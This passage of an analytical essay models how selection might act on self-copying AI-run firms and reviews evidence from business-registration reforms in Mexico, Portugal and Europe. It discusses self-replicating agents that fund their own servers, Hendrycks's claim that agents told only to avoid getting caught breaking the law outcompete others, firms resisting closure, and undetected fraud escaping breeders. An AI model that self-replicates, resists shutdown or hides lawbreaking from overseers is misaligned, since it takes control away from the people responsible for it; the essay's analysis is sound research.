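The time also depends heavily on the size of the advantage. An advantage of 1 percent takes about 460 generations, or nearly nine years of weekly copying, while an advantage of 20 percent takes about 25 generations, or half a year. The starting share matters less. A trait that starts in only one firm in a thousand takes about 142 generations.

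Cheap founding speeds up selection only if firms also die quickly, because it does not shorten generations by itself. At the original mortality rate in the crowding example, firms last ten years on average, and the trait would take about 940 years to reach half of them. If firms lasted five weeks on average, it would take about nine years.

The speedup also requires the 5 percent advantage to hold when generations get shorter. A three-month reserve gets a firm through a bad quarter. A firm that lasts five years will probably have one, but a firm that leaves its copies within a week and then closes may not. If the trait's advantage stays at about 1 percent a year however often launchers copy the firms, the trait still takes about 470 years to spread to half of them. Shorter generations speed up selection only for traits that help each time a firm starts or copies itself, such as passing a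 bank's identity check or catching the launcher's attention. There are probably fewer such traits than Hendrycks's remark about generations suggests.

### How exactly firms copy

Human-run firms already pass traits on. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, studied Silicon Valley law firms between 1946 and 1996. Phillips found that when a lawyer leaves one firm to found another, the resources and routines the founder takes along improve the offshoot's chances of survival and harm the parent's. This is good evidence that a firm's origins affect how long it lasts, at least in one profession in one region. It is weaker evidence of inherited traits, because a founder who brings along paying clients will do better even if the new firm works differently from the old one. Later research on Silicon Valley law firms comes closer to showing inheritance in the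 strict sense, because it links the parent firm's gender hierarchy to women's chances of advancement in the offshoot.

Software would change both parts of this process. A lawyer who leaves takes something away from the old firm, but copying a template leaves the original intact. The lawyer also takes only what one person knows. A trait with a 5 percent advantage declines if more than about one copy in 21 loses it, and people who found firms from memory probably lose habits more often than that.

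Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, applied the point to whole companies in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He took up the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why excellent corporations don't clone themselves until their descendants fill every market. Branwen answered that corporations are made up of people, who can't be copied. If every worker and manager is an AI system, an owner could copy a successful team or an entire firm, along with what it has learned.

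Patel's argument is convincing for what happens inside a firm. It applies less to customers, suppliers and reputation, which stay with the original firm when someone copies its staff. It leaves open whether copied firms fail less often than other new firms. People also decide what the copies may do. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, compares the routines that hold a firm's working knowledge to genes, but notes that routines, unlike genes, operate inside governance structures that people designed.

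### Why the trait that spreads need not be useful

Fitness in the Price equation is a count of copies, not a measure of usefulness, so a trait that cuts the owner's profit by 10 percent but raises the number of copies by 5 percent still reaches half of the firms in 94 generations.

Organizational ecologists made a similar point about human organizations long before AI. In *Structural inertia and organizational change* (1984), Hannan and Freeman argued that selection favors reliable and accountable organizations, and from this they derived the field's premise that organizations rarely change their core features. A payroll company has to pay the right people on the right day every month and be able to explain where the money went. It can do both only if it works in nearly the same way each month, and the routines that keep it the same also make it hard to change. Customers prefer reliable companies,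 so the survivors resist change as a side effect. In this argument inertia results from selection, whereas Hannan and Freeman's earlier work had assumed it.

In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) prove that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population, one that no new organizations enter. Selection for inertia is stronger when an organization's parts depend on each other in more intricate ways and when its leaders can see less of how those parts connect. An AI-run firm might fit this description well, since few people can foresee how a small change to a language model's instructions will affect the rest of the business.

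The theorem assumes a closed population, so it does not carry over directly to mass founding, where thousands of new firms enter every week. Median inertia would then depend mostly on the newcomers. It could still rise if founders copied the firms that had lasted longest, but it might not if they kept introducing new designs.

Hendrycks applies the argument to AI systems and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Useful assistants spread, but so do assistants that only appear useful, since buyers can't always tell the difference. Owners are also more likely to switch off a system when that is easy than when the system has become part of daily operations. He expects agents told not to get caught breaking the law to do better on average than agents told not to break it, because they have more options. None of this requires an AI system to want to survive, just as a parasitic fluke has no intentions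 when it drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a cow will eat it.

These cases are hypothetical, and Hendrycks's own example of browsers is partly a counterexample. Microsoft shipped Internet Explorer with its software and stopped users from removing it, which is close to a self-perpetuating trait. Users left it anyway because it was slow, unstable and incompatible with many sites. Selection favored the more useful browser because users, whose choices spread it, could compare the two. For AI-run firms, the danger is therefore greatest where a firm decides on its own copying, or where a launcher copies whatever is still running without checking what it earns.

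Qu and colleagues describe how a firm could decide when to copy itself. An agent that has saved more than a set "replication budget" rents another server and installs a copy of itself there. In one arrangement they list, each copy keeps all its revenue. In another, which they call a taxation model, each copy has a private wallet and a second one that it shares with the developer. Other things equal, a firm that pays its developer spreads more slowly. If each firm earns a surplus of $10 a day and copies itself every time it has saved $1,000, the number of untaxed firms doubles every 100 days. If the developer takes 20 percent of the surplus, the number doubles every 125 days. After 500 days, one untaxed firm has become 32 and one taxed firm has become 16.

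The developer could reverse this by spending the tax on founding more firms of the taxed kind. The simplest version of the Price equation that Harré gives for economic organizations helps here because it measures selection at two levels:

w̄·Δπ̄ = Cov_g(w_g, π_g) + E_g[Cov_i(w_ig, π_ig)]

In this formula, π is performance, g is a group and i is a member of it. Fitness is not scaled to an average of 1, so the average w̄ appears on the left. The Cov_g term measures whether better-performing groups grow faster, and the Cov_i term measures whether better-performing members increase their share of their group. Harré's groups are units such as teams, departments or firms, but the same split can be applied to launchers and their fleets. Within a fleet, firms that hoard cash may outlast firms that pay it out. But a launcher whose firms hoard cash receives less money to found new ones, so fleets that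 pay out more may grow faster. Whether hoarding spreads overall depends on which effect is larger, and no one has measured either for AI-run firms.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

In the projects closest to a real test, an agent has to earn its own running costs and may pay for copies of itself. One is Automaton, an open-source project started by Sigil Wen of Conway Research, whose slogan is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), each agent gets a cryptocurrency wallet that it can use to rent computing power, buy web domains and pay for its language model without a human approving each step. It can also edit its own code. COAI's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* adds that a successful agent creates child agents, which inherit its "constitution" but develop their own survival strategies.

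This design meets all three of Lewontin's conditions on paper, but there are few observations of it in practice. In *Surviving as an AI Agent* (Tiphis), an agent called Fortune Cat describes paying for its own computing on Wen's platform for more than 230 hours. Nobody has verified the account, and an agent can stay online for ten days on its starting money alone. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, carried a report of another agent that paid for services over a Bitcoin payment network and created one child on one server. A single child shows that copying is possible, but selection needs many copies that differ.

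*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites tests in which language models could rent cloud servers and write self-spreading code but could not reliably set up working copies of themselves unaided. It warns that models could overcome the remaining barriers within a few generations, so these results may already be out of date.

The most detailed evidence comes from a simulation without a language model. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built software that rents a server, shares freely licensed videos from it and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours, fixed rules determine whether the server renews its lease, pays for a child server or, if nearly out of money, sends its remaining funds to the richest other server. They ran the real code on a private copy of the Bitcoin network, with a stand-in for the server rental company.

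Each server had one inherited trait, caution, which set how many days of running costs it had to have left after paying for a child. The requirement ranged from 81 days for the least cautious to 114 for the most cautious. Each child's caution differed slightly at random from its parent's, and the software also moved it a fifth of the way toward a middle value of 0.5.

With a starting sum of 10,000 euros and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days and died out on day 153. With income, it ran for 510 simulated days and recorded 268 births and 190 deaths. While income flowed, servers with below-median caution had about 50 percent more children per day than the others. When income stopped, cautious servers died slightly more often than the others, though Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected them to die less often. They conclude that selection favored low caution.

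The makeup of the fleet only partly supports this. Average caution fell from 0.50 to about 0.47 in the early generations, consistent with their conclusion, but then rose to about 0.56 by the eighth, though few servers contributed to that last average. Between day 90 and day 450, the share of servers with middling caution fell from 43 to 16 percent, while the least and most cautious groups both grew, and the most cautious group ended slightly larger than the least cautious. These figures come from a single run with income, so chance could have produced much of the pattern. The higher birth rate also followed almost directly from the rules, which let less cautious servers have children sooner.

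The experiment couldn't have favored useful servers either, because the simulated income didn't depend on how well a server shared videos. Dogariu and Pouwelse divided the payments among the servers at random and set them at ten times the rent, partly to make up for transactions that the test network lost. They estimate that in real use the fleet's storage would cost about ten times the commercial price, so it would have to find customers who value content that is hard to take down.

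In their results, average caution could be followed for only about eight generations in 510 days, or about one every two months, even with this generous income. At that pace, 94 generations would take more than 16 years. Copying the program takes little time, but each server first has to save enough money for a child. For agents that fund their own copies, generation time therefore depends mainly on earnings, and weekly generations would require very profitable firms or very cheap copies.

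Language-model agents can also pass on traits without copying themselves. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents with limited lifespans live in a simulated world where food is scarce. They can reproduce, and they can write documents that outlast them and influence later agents. *TerraLingua* reports cooperative norms, division of labor and attempts at governance, and traces differences between runs to particular inventions. These agents gather food instead of earning money, so they are a loose model of firms. But AI-run firms that read the same manuals or share the same tools could pick up each other's traits in the same way, without any firm dying.

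A launcher can spread a trait even more directly by updating existing firms. Each of Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers checks an online code repository every minute and installs any changes, so one edit reaches the whole fleet. Automaton agents also check for updates, according to TBPN Digest. A launcher could make every firm keep a three-month reserve within an afternoon, while selection would take 94 generations to spread the same trait from 1 percent of firms to half. The launcher could also delete a trait that selection had spread for years. In the Price equation, such an update belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term, and it would work just as well if no firm ever closed.

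## The view that faster turnover weakens selection

The estimate that a trait with a 5 percent advantage takes 94 generations to spread from 1 percent of firms to half assumes that the advantage stays at 5 percent however briefly firms live, that every copy keeps the trait, and that luck averages out across a large population. It also assumes that firms themselves are copied, although many launchers will copy a template and discard the firms. Each assumption is less likely to hold as turnover rises.

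### Advantages that take years to earn

A cash reserve helps a firm only in a bad quarter. If launchers copy firms every week, five years contain about 260 generations. A reserve that lets a firm leave 5 percent more copies over those five years therefore gives it an advantage of only 1.05^(1/260) − 1, or about 0.019 percent, per generation. At that rate, as noted earlier, the reserve would take 470 years to spread to half of the firms.

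Shorter generations don't strengthen selection for a trait that prevents none of the extra deaths. Suppose that bad quarters close 1 percent of unprepared firms a year and that a reserve prevents all of those closures. The ratio of firms with a reserve to firms without one then grows by about 1 percent a year, because all other causes of death remove both kinds equally. This remains true if those other causes raise mortality from 0.1 to 10 deaths per firm per year. Selection of this kind doesn't need copying. *From episodes to populations* describes a system in which selection comes from differences in lifetime alone.

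Some traits, such as passing a bank's identity check, do help at every founding. Faster turnover can also bring new causes of death that a trait could prevent. If launchers close any firm that makes no sale in its first weeks, a trait that brings early sales, such as deep discounts or misleading advertisements, will save some firms every week. At 10 deaths per firm per year, a trait that prevents one death in 20 spreads from 1 percent of firms to half in about nine years.

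So faster turnover speeds up selection for traits that prevent the deaths it causes, but doesn't affect selection for traits like a reserve. It would weaken selection for those traits only if it did some separate harm, most likely through copying.

### Losing the trait in copying

A copied firm may not inherit the trait of holding a reserve if the launcher shortens the prompt, moves the firm to a different language model, or forgets a setting. This risk arises once per founding, so shorter generations don't change the risk per generation, but they do reduce the reserve's advantage per generation.

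The biophysical chemist Manfred Eigen studied the same conflict in 1971, in genetic sequences that mutate as they multiply. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, reduce it to two types. Each type has a replacement rate, which is its fitness multiplied by the share of its copies that stay true to type. The fitter type persists only if its replacement rate is the higher one:

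w₁(1 − u₁) > w₂(1 − u₂)

If the rival type has a fitness of 1 and loses no copies, this becomes

(1 + s)(1 − u) > 1

where s is the trait's advantage and u is the share of copies that lose it. The error threshold is the value of u at which the two sides are equal. Above it, the fitter type disappears from the population even though each of its members leaves more offspring.

If 1 percent of copies lose a trait with a 5 percent advantage, the left side is 1.04 and the trait spreads, but only to about 79 percent of firms, because copying keeps producing firms without it. If the advantage is 0.019 percent and the loss rate is the same, the left side is 0.990, and the trait's share shrinks by about 1 percent a week, halving in 16 months. With that advantage, the trait survives only if no more than about one copy in 5,300 loses it.

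With a 1 percent loss per copy, the reserve spreads only if launchers copy firms less often than about once a year. It becomes common when a generation lasts five years and disappears when a generation lasts a week, even though the reserve, the bad quarters and the loss per copy are the same in both cases. Of the arguments on this side, this one shows most directly how faster turnover could reverse selection as well as fail to speed it up.

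Launchers could avoid the problem, because computers copy files almost perfectly. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich note that plant and animal cells make no more than about one error per 10 billion DNA letters copied. They leave open whether variation among AI systems will come from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes. For firms, deliberate changes are almost certainly the larger source. A launcher who wants exact copies can have a program compare each new firm's files with the template, which would bring u close to zero. Agents that can rewrite their own code, like those in the Automaton project, would probably lose traits far more often.

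The formula also exaggerates the danger in two ways. First, only errors that remove the trait itself reduce its advantage. If 1 percent of all copies come out broken, with or without the trait, both groups lose the same share and the reserve still spreads. Second, lost traits can come back. Bull and colleagues show that if some copies regain the better type, there is strictly no error threshold, although a small amount of recovery makes little practical difference. A launcher who notices that firms with a reserve last longer can restore the instruction. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* adds that the threshold depends on the assumed pattern of fitness differences between types, and that most studies have assumed the same rather unrealistic one.

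### Few launchers, more luck

The error threshold would remove a weak trait even from an infinitely large population, where chance plays no part. In a real population, chance matters too. Suppose there are 500 firms with equal prospects, and each new firm copies an existing one at random. Some firms will be copied three times and others never, so the share of firms with any given trait will rise and fall by chance, which is called drift. If drift continues long enough and no new variants appear, every firm ends up with the same variant.

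Drift is stronger in small populations, but the number of firms is a poor measure of how strong it is. Population geneticists use the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealized population, with equal prospects and random copying as above, that would drift as fast as the real one. For a population of constant size N, Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, give

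Nₑ = (N − 1) / σ²

where σ² is the variance in the number of copies that each member leaves. If all members have equal prospects, σ² is about 1 and Nₑ is about N. If a few members leave most of the copies, σ² is large and Nₑ is much smaller than N. Past collapses reduce it too. Deffner and colleagues calculate that a group of 1,000 people that shrank to 10 people ten generations ago has an effective size of only about 92. A platform ban that closed all but ten of 1,000 firms would have a similar effect, even if launchers replaced the closed firms within a week.

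Deffner and colleagues study how people learn from one another, and one of their cases closely resembles mass founding. In each generation, R randomly chosen members serve as models, and everyone in the next generation copies one of them. The effective size is then R, however large N is. If ten launchers found nearly all of the 500 firms in a population, and each copies one firm at a time, σ² is about 50 and Nₑ is 10, and Nₑ would still be 10 with 50,000 firms.

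Motoo Kimura, a geneticist, worked out how the effective size affects a trait's chance of taking over. In the form that *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives, for organisms with one copy of each gene, the chance that every member eventually has the trait is

(1 − e^(−2·Nₑ·s·p)) / (1 − e^(−2·Nₑ·s))

where p is the share of members that have the trait at the start. A trait that makes no difference has a chance equal to its starting share, so a trait in one firm out of 500 takes over once in 500 times. Useful traits do better than that and harmful ones do worse, but how much better or worse depends on Nₑ multiplied by s. When the product is far above 1, selection mostly decides. When it is far below 1, a useful trait does hardly better than a useless one.

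For a trait that 1 percent of firms have at the start, Kimura's formula gives these chances of taking over:

| Effect of the trait | Nₑ = 10 | Nₑ = 500 | Nₑ = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% advantage | 1.6% | 39% | almost 100% |
| 0.019% advantage | 1.0% | 1.1% | 17% |
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% disadvantage | 0.6% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Among 500 equally influential firms, even a trait with the 5 percent advantage fails to take over about six times in ten, because a trait that starts in five firms can easily die out before it spreads. With ten launchers, that trait does little better than a neutral one, and a harmful trait takes over more than half as often as a neutral one.

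With an advantage of 0.019 percent, the product reaches 1 only when the effective population is about 5,300 firms, compared with 20 for a 5 percent advantage. Crowding makes 5,300 hard to reach. In the earlier example, making founding a hundred times easier raised the population from 500 to only about 2,040 firms, and the effective population would be even smaller if some launchers founded many more firms than others. The crowding view therefore partly supports the idea that faster turnover weakens selection, at least for traits whose advantage builds up over years.

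Having few launchers also reduces the variation that selection needs. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* reviews a model in which copying errors add variants and drift removes them. In that model, two randomly chosen members share a variant with probability 1/(1 + θ), where θ = 2Nₑu, Nₑ is the effective population size, and u is now the chance that a copy introduces a new variant. If 1 percent of copies introduce a new variant, two firms match 9 percent of the time when the effective size is 500 and 83 percent of the time when it is 10.

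Faster turnover also speeds up drift, which, like selection, happens generation by generation. A useless trait that starts in one firm and happens to spread to all of them takes about 2Nₑ generations on average to do so, or about 20 weeks with ten launchers and weekly copying. Every firm could end up sharing some self-perpetuating trait within months by luck alone, so rapid change among AI-run firms would not be evidence of selection.

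This argument would be weaker if cheap founding produced thousands of independent founders, each with their own design, because the effective population size would then be large. Much would depend on where founders got their designs. Deffner and colleagues simulated people who learn only from their contacts. When a few people had most of the contacts, the effective size fell well below the actual number of people, but when people learned mainly within small local clusters, it was slightly higher than the actual number. A public marketplace where the most popular templates attract most of the copying would resemble the first case, even with a million users.

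The other, more important limit is that the result Nₑ = R assumes chance picks the models. A launcher can instead choose a template because its firms did well, which is selection even if only ten people make such choices.

### Selection on templates

If launchers treat firms as disposable, selection may not favor traits that keep a single firm going, because a firm that resists closure only ties up money that the launcher could spend on new firms. Boudry and Friederich recall Richard Dawkins's point that organisms are too short-lived to be the lasting unit in evolution, whereas pieces of DNA persist across generations. A social insect can therefore evolve to die defending its hive, since its relatives carry the same genes. An AI-run firm that closes after five weeks resembles the insect, and its template resembles the genes. In Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, the AI writer Eric Drexler makes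 a similar point about machine learning, where selection acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures."

Under this argument, selection moves from firms to templates but does not necessarily weaken, and it could be much faster among templates. A launcher could found 500 firms from each of two templates and compare them after a month. If 84 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other are still running, the launcher can found every later firm from the better template. Selection among firms would take 94 generations or more to achieve what this single decision does. If the true survival rates are 84 and 80 percent, a comparison of this size picks the better template about 19 times out of 20.

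Comparisons like this can't reliably detect very small advantages. If the better template's survival rate is 80.015 percent rather than 80 percent, the launcher would need close to 40 million firms from each template for the same confidence. With 500 of each, the choice is almost random. Selection among templates therefore works quickly on differences that show up within weeks, but it hardly favors a reserve that matters once in several years, unless the launcher waits years or reasons that a reserve is sensible.

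AI developers already select among versions of their systems. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats evaluating candidates and keeping the best as the AI counterpart of differences in reproductive success. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests it on programming tasks. Performance largely determines which agents produce further versions. The agents' survival doesn't depend on any market, which supports the claim that the version, or template, is the unit of selection. It also means that such systems show how fast templates can improve on a test that people set, but nothing about how firms survive.

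### Breeding

Choosing which templates to relaunch is closer to breeding than to natural selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) illustrates the difference with horse breeders, who make selection reflect human goals by deciding which horses mate. Boudry and Friederich use this distinction against Hendrycks, who argues that competition will favor selfish AI systems. They accept that AI systems vary, inherit features and spread at different rates, but say that the same is true of dogs, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing the aggressive ones from breeding. In their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. They would expect selfish traits to build up as Hendrycks predicts only in a population that has "gone feral", meaning that its members breed without human control.

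This argument suggests that faster turnover would give launchers more chances to select for what they want, usually profit. Firms that hoard cash or resist closure would then become rarer, unless hoarding also makes money. Breeding can be very strong selection, so the argument doesn't show that turnover weakens selection in general.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. They doubt that the breeder's control will last. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that where people openly share AI models and agent templates, copying is easy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, only with many breeders, as when medieval farmers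 developed crop varieties without a central plan. He adds that breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on a single kind of AI, just as breeders have produced many kinds of dog. His answer is convincing for launchers who look at what each firm does, but it applies less well to a launcher who automatically refounds whatever has not yet closed. Darwin called selection of this sort, in which people favor some animals without aiming at any particular result, "unconscious selection", and placed it between deliberate breeding and nature.

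In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even when people control it fully, because breeders of complex systems can judge only outward behavior and will miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a launcher who watches 500 firms for a month sees 15,000 days of trading. If a template makes a firm defraud its customers on one day in 100,000, the launcher has only about a one in seven chance of seeing it before founding thousands more. Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that people will probably be unable to see inside such systems and that this carries some risk, but replies that dog breeders knew nothing of genetics either. His comparison doesn't fit this case, because dog breeders never had to replace a whole breed within a month.

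The launcher could also be an AI system. Boudry and Friederich expect that an AI able to plan its own copying would choose by explicit criteria, so selection would still not be blind. They may be right, but this is less reassuring than the dog example because the criteria need not be a person's. If the AI aims to have as many firms running as possible, deliberate breeding and natural selection would favor much the same traits.

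### Three things to measure

Three quantities would decide between the two views of turnover, and all of them are measurable in principle.

The effect of faster turnover on selection depends partly on whether a trait's advantage comes with each founding or builds up with time. To find out, a researcher would compare firms with and without the trait among launchers who copy firms at different speeds. If firms with the trait leave 5 percent more copies per generation among both weekly and yearly copiers, the advantage comes with each founding, and faster turnover speeds up selection. If the advantage per generation is about 50 times smaller among weekly copiers, it builds up with time. Records of why firms closed would help by showing which deaths the trait prevents and how often those deaths occur.

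The second quantity is copying fidelity. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tool libraries and deployment settings. They want the records for safety audits, but a researcher could also use them to count how many copies lack a trait that their parent had. The researcher would need to separate accidental losses from deliberate changes, since a launcher who removes a trait on purpose is selecting against it. The researcher would also need to record features that one template borrows from another. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when AI developers share improvements freely across lineages, because one lineage's success no longer stays within that lineage.

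The last is the number of independent launchers, which a plain count would overstate. A better figure is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each launcher's share of foundings. If ten launchers each found 9 percent of the firms and a thousand others share the remaining 10 percent equally, this gives about 12, not 1,010. Launchers who use the same template should count as one, which would lower the figure further. State registers do not record templates, but a platform that checks every founder's identity, as Naïve does, could at least calculate the launchers' shares. If the effective number is 12 and launchers don't choose templates by results, Nₑ·s is only 0.6 for a trait with a full 5 percent advantage at every founding, so luck would still largely decide whether the trait spread.

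## Whether cheaper registration produced more lasting firms

Governments have been making companies quicker and cheaper to register for more than twenty years, and economists have counted the firms founded afterward. These reforms are the closest thing to a test of cheap founding from before AI agents could do the paperwork. Of the four costs of founding a firm, they reduced only registration and, in some countries, part of the start-up capital.

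Interest in such reforms grew after *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) compared the rules for starting a firm in 85 countries. The study used the same hypothetical firm in each country, a locally owned limited company with 5 to 50 employees in the largest city. In 1999 its founder needed on average about 10 procedures, 47 business days and fees equal to 47 percent of a year's income per head. A Canadian founder could finish in two days for $280, while one in Mozambique needed at least 149 business days. Some founders could pay to finish sooner. In Georgia the official route took 69 business days and cost $375, but an advisory firm would handle everything in three days for $610.

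Countries with heavier rules had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but no better products and no less pollution. These are correlations between countries, and they don't show how many firms would appear if one country cut its rules. Branstetter, Lima and colleagues point out in *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation* that countries with heavy entry rules also tend to be worse governed in other ways. Governments went ahead with reforms anyway, and Djankov's later survey, also titled *The Regulation of Entry* (2012), counted 193 of them in 116 countries between 2003 and 2008. Mexico and Portugal introduced their reforms town by town, which let researchers compare places that had the reform with places that didn't have it yet.

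### Mexico's two-day license

From 2002 the Mexican federal government helped municipalities open one-stop registration offices. A small firm in a low-risk trade, such as a video store or a furniture workshop, could get its operating license there in two days instead of about thirty. Kaplan, Piedra and Seira (2011), in *Entry regulation and business start-ups*, measured the offices' effect with social security records, which cover every business that has a registered employee.

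They first compared municipalities that had opened an office with those that hadn't, and found no gain. They distrust that result because the US slowdown of the early 2000s hit the early joiners harder. Their preferred method compares eligible trades with ineligible ones, such as bars and hospitals, in the same municipality. It shows about 5 percent more new firms a month in the eligible trades, or two to three extra firms per municipality. Estimates using other comparison groups range from 4 to 8 percent.

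The gain disappeared after about 15 months. Crowding can't explain this, because the reform added too few firms. If a year's foundings equal a tenth of existing firms, 5 percent more foundings for 15 months raise density by only about 0.6 percent. The reform more likely drew on a limited stock of people who were ready to register, and the stock ran out. Kaplan and colleagues also suggest that municipalities may have publicized the offices best when they first opened.

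The added firms seem to have been larger and more likely to survive than the usual new firm. Jobs in new firms rose by about 10 percent, twice the increase in the number of firms, so the added firms had roughly twice as many employees as an ordinary new one. The exit rate of new firms in eligible trades was also 20 percent lower after the reform. Kaplan and colleagues suspect, but can't show, that many of these firms were older businesses that had been operating informally. If so, they had already survived their riskiest years, and registering them made new firms look more durable without any business lasting longer.

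Bruhn (2011), in *License to Sell*, evaluated the same program with household surveys and reached a different conclusion about who registered. In her data, the extra owners were former wage earners, and owners of unregistered businesses were no more likely to register than before. Both studies report a 5 percent rise, but Bruhn's is in the total number of registered businesses, while Kaplan and colleagues' is in the number of new ones each month. By Kaplan and colleagues' calculation, Bruhn's estimate means about 251 extra firms per municipality each quarter, compared with 9 to 15 in their own estimate.

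Kaplan and colleagues argue that the larger figure can't be right. If Bruhn's effect had continued at the same pace until July 2006, the program would have created almost 80,000 firms, but only 75,168 had registered through it by then, including those that would have opened anyway. They think the survey data inflated her estimate, because interviewers treated a business as registered if the owner could give its name. If a factory worker lost a job in the slowdown and opened a stall with a name, the stall would have counted as a new registered business.

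Their argument about the size of the effect is convincing, although their records also have a gap. They estimate that the social security data may miss firms that register for tax but not for social security, equal to up to 45 percent of the number recorded. Including these firms would raise the effect only to about 7 percent. But firms with no employees are most like AI-run firms, and the reform could have affected them more than the rest.

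The Mexican authorities had presented all 75,168 registrations as the program's achievement, but Kaplan and colleagues attribute about 4,000 of them to it, roughly one in nineteen. A platform's count of the companies its AI agents have formed would likewise overstate its effect, since some of those founders would otherwise have filled in the forms themselves. The World Bank's *Starting a business* credits a simpler license in Peru with nearly quintupling registrations, to 8,517 in a year, but this compares one year with the next and has no control group. An existing informal business can register for the first time only once, so much of such a surge is bound to be temporary.

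### Portugal's one-hour company

Until 2005, a founder in Portugal had to complete 11 procedures, fill in 20 forms and documents, wait 54 to 78 days and pay almost €2,000 to register a firm. The "On the Spot Firm" program reduced this to about an hour in a single office and a €360 fee. Founders could choose a pre-approved name and standard articles of association.

The government had opened these offices in 144 of 308 counties by the end of 2009. Branstetter and colleagues used a compulsory annual survey of firms with at least one employee to compare foundings in each county in the months before and after its office opened. Foundings rose by about 17 percent, or two extra firms a month per 100,000 inhabitants. The researchers saw no unusual trend before the openings and no sign that the effect was fading, though their data end in 2008. They estimate that the program added about 4,500 firms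 and 17,500 jobs nationwide in its first two years.

One result suggests that the cheaper procedure was not the only cause of the rise in foundings. When counties that already had an office opened a second, foundings rose again, by about three firms a month per 100,000 inhabitants, even though the fee and the wait stayed the same. Only 12 counties did this, so the second rise may be due to chance. If it is not, publicity or a shorter trip must account for part of the gain.

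The added firms were mostly small firms in farming, construction and retail, with no clear rise in high-technology industries. Their founders tended to be older and less educated than other founders, and a larger share were women. The share of new firms that survived their first two years fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, from about 83 percent.

The added firms made up only about a seventh of all new firms, so a drop of that size overall suggests a much larger one among them. If the other firms did as well as before, only about 55 to 63 percent of the added firms can have lasted two years. Even so, the reform produced more lasting firms. For every 100 firms opened before the reform, founders now opened 117, and about 93 of those were still running after two years, compared with 83 before. Crowding may also explain part of the drop, since the extra firms could have shortened the lives of the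 others.

Branstetter and colleagues expected weaker entrants, and their model shows why. A founder pays a fee F, gives up a wage, and learns after one period how lucky the business is. An unlucky founder closes it and goes back to a job. If a is the profit per period that the founder expects above the wage, and luck can move it by up to u in either direction, their condition for founding simplifies to

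a + (a + u)² / (4u) ≥ F

A firm survives into the second period with probability (a + u)/(2u). A lower fee F lets in founders with a lower a, whose firms are more likely to close. Suppose u is €10,000. At a fee of €2,000, the weakest founder who enters expects to earn €335 less than the wage, and the firm has a 48 percent chance of surviving. At a fee of €360, the weakest founder expects to earn €1,462 less than the wage, and the firm has a 43 percent chance. These founders enter because they can keep the firm if it does well and close it otherwise.

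### Lower capital requirements in Europe

Many European countries also made founders put a minimum sum into a new limited company. The company can spend this money on the business, but the founder has to find it first. In the mid-2000s an Austrian founder needed €38,500, of which €3,500 went on fees and other set-up costs, while a British founder needed €427.

Between 1999 and 2003 the European Court of Justice established that a founder in one member state could incorporate a company in another and do all of the company's business at home. In *Where Do Firms Incorporate*, Becht, Mayer and Wagner (2007) searched the records of more than two million British companies and found that, from 2003 to 2006, founders from other EU states set up over 67,000 private companies in Britain that did no business there. About 41,000 of these came from Germany. The yearly number from Germany grew from 600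 in 1997 to more than 16,000 in 2006.

The increase was largest from countries with high capital requirements or set-up costs. The time and number of procedures needed to register at home made no measurable difference. Specialist agents did the British paperwork for many of these founders. This suggests that money matters more than speed, and AI agents mainly make registration faster.

These figures reflect where founders registered more than how many founders there were. A German shopkeeper who chose a British company might otherwise have formed a German one, although Becht and colleagues note that some founders probably lacked the capital to incorporate at home. They could not study how long the companies survived because their database drops many companies after they close.

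*Minimum Capital and Cross-Border Firm Formation in Europe* (Gelter, 2024) covers 31 countries from 1995 to 2020 and also finds that higher minimum capital requirements led more founders to incorporate in Britain. Ending very high requirements brought many back, while ending small ones had no discernible effect. Some founders put in capital even when they don't have to. France abolished its €7,500 minimum in 2003, and a year later 31 percent of new companies of the affected type in the Paris area had less capital than the old minimum, but few of those had only one euro.

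The best recent evidence on whether the added firms last comes from Norway. *Regulating Entrepreneurship* (Bacher, Fagereng and colleagues, 2025) found that a 70 percent cut in the capital requirement nearly doubled entry, with no change in survival rates, profitability, productivity or debt. Entry stayed high in later years. An earlier draft (Bacher, Fagereng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the requirement fell from $17,000 to $5,000 and that the new founders had IQ scores, past incomes and education similar to those of earlier founders. Their firms had fewer assets and less revenue. Some of these founders might otherwise have traded as sole proprietors, so the number of businesses may have grown less than the number of incorporations.

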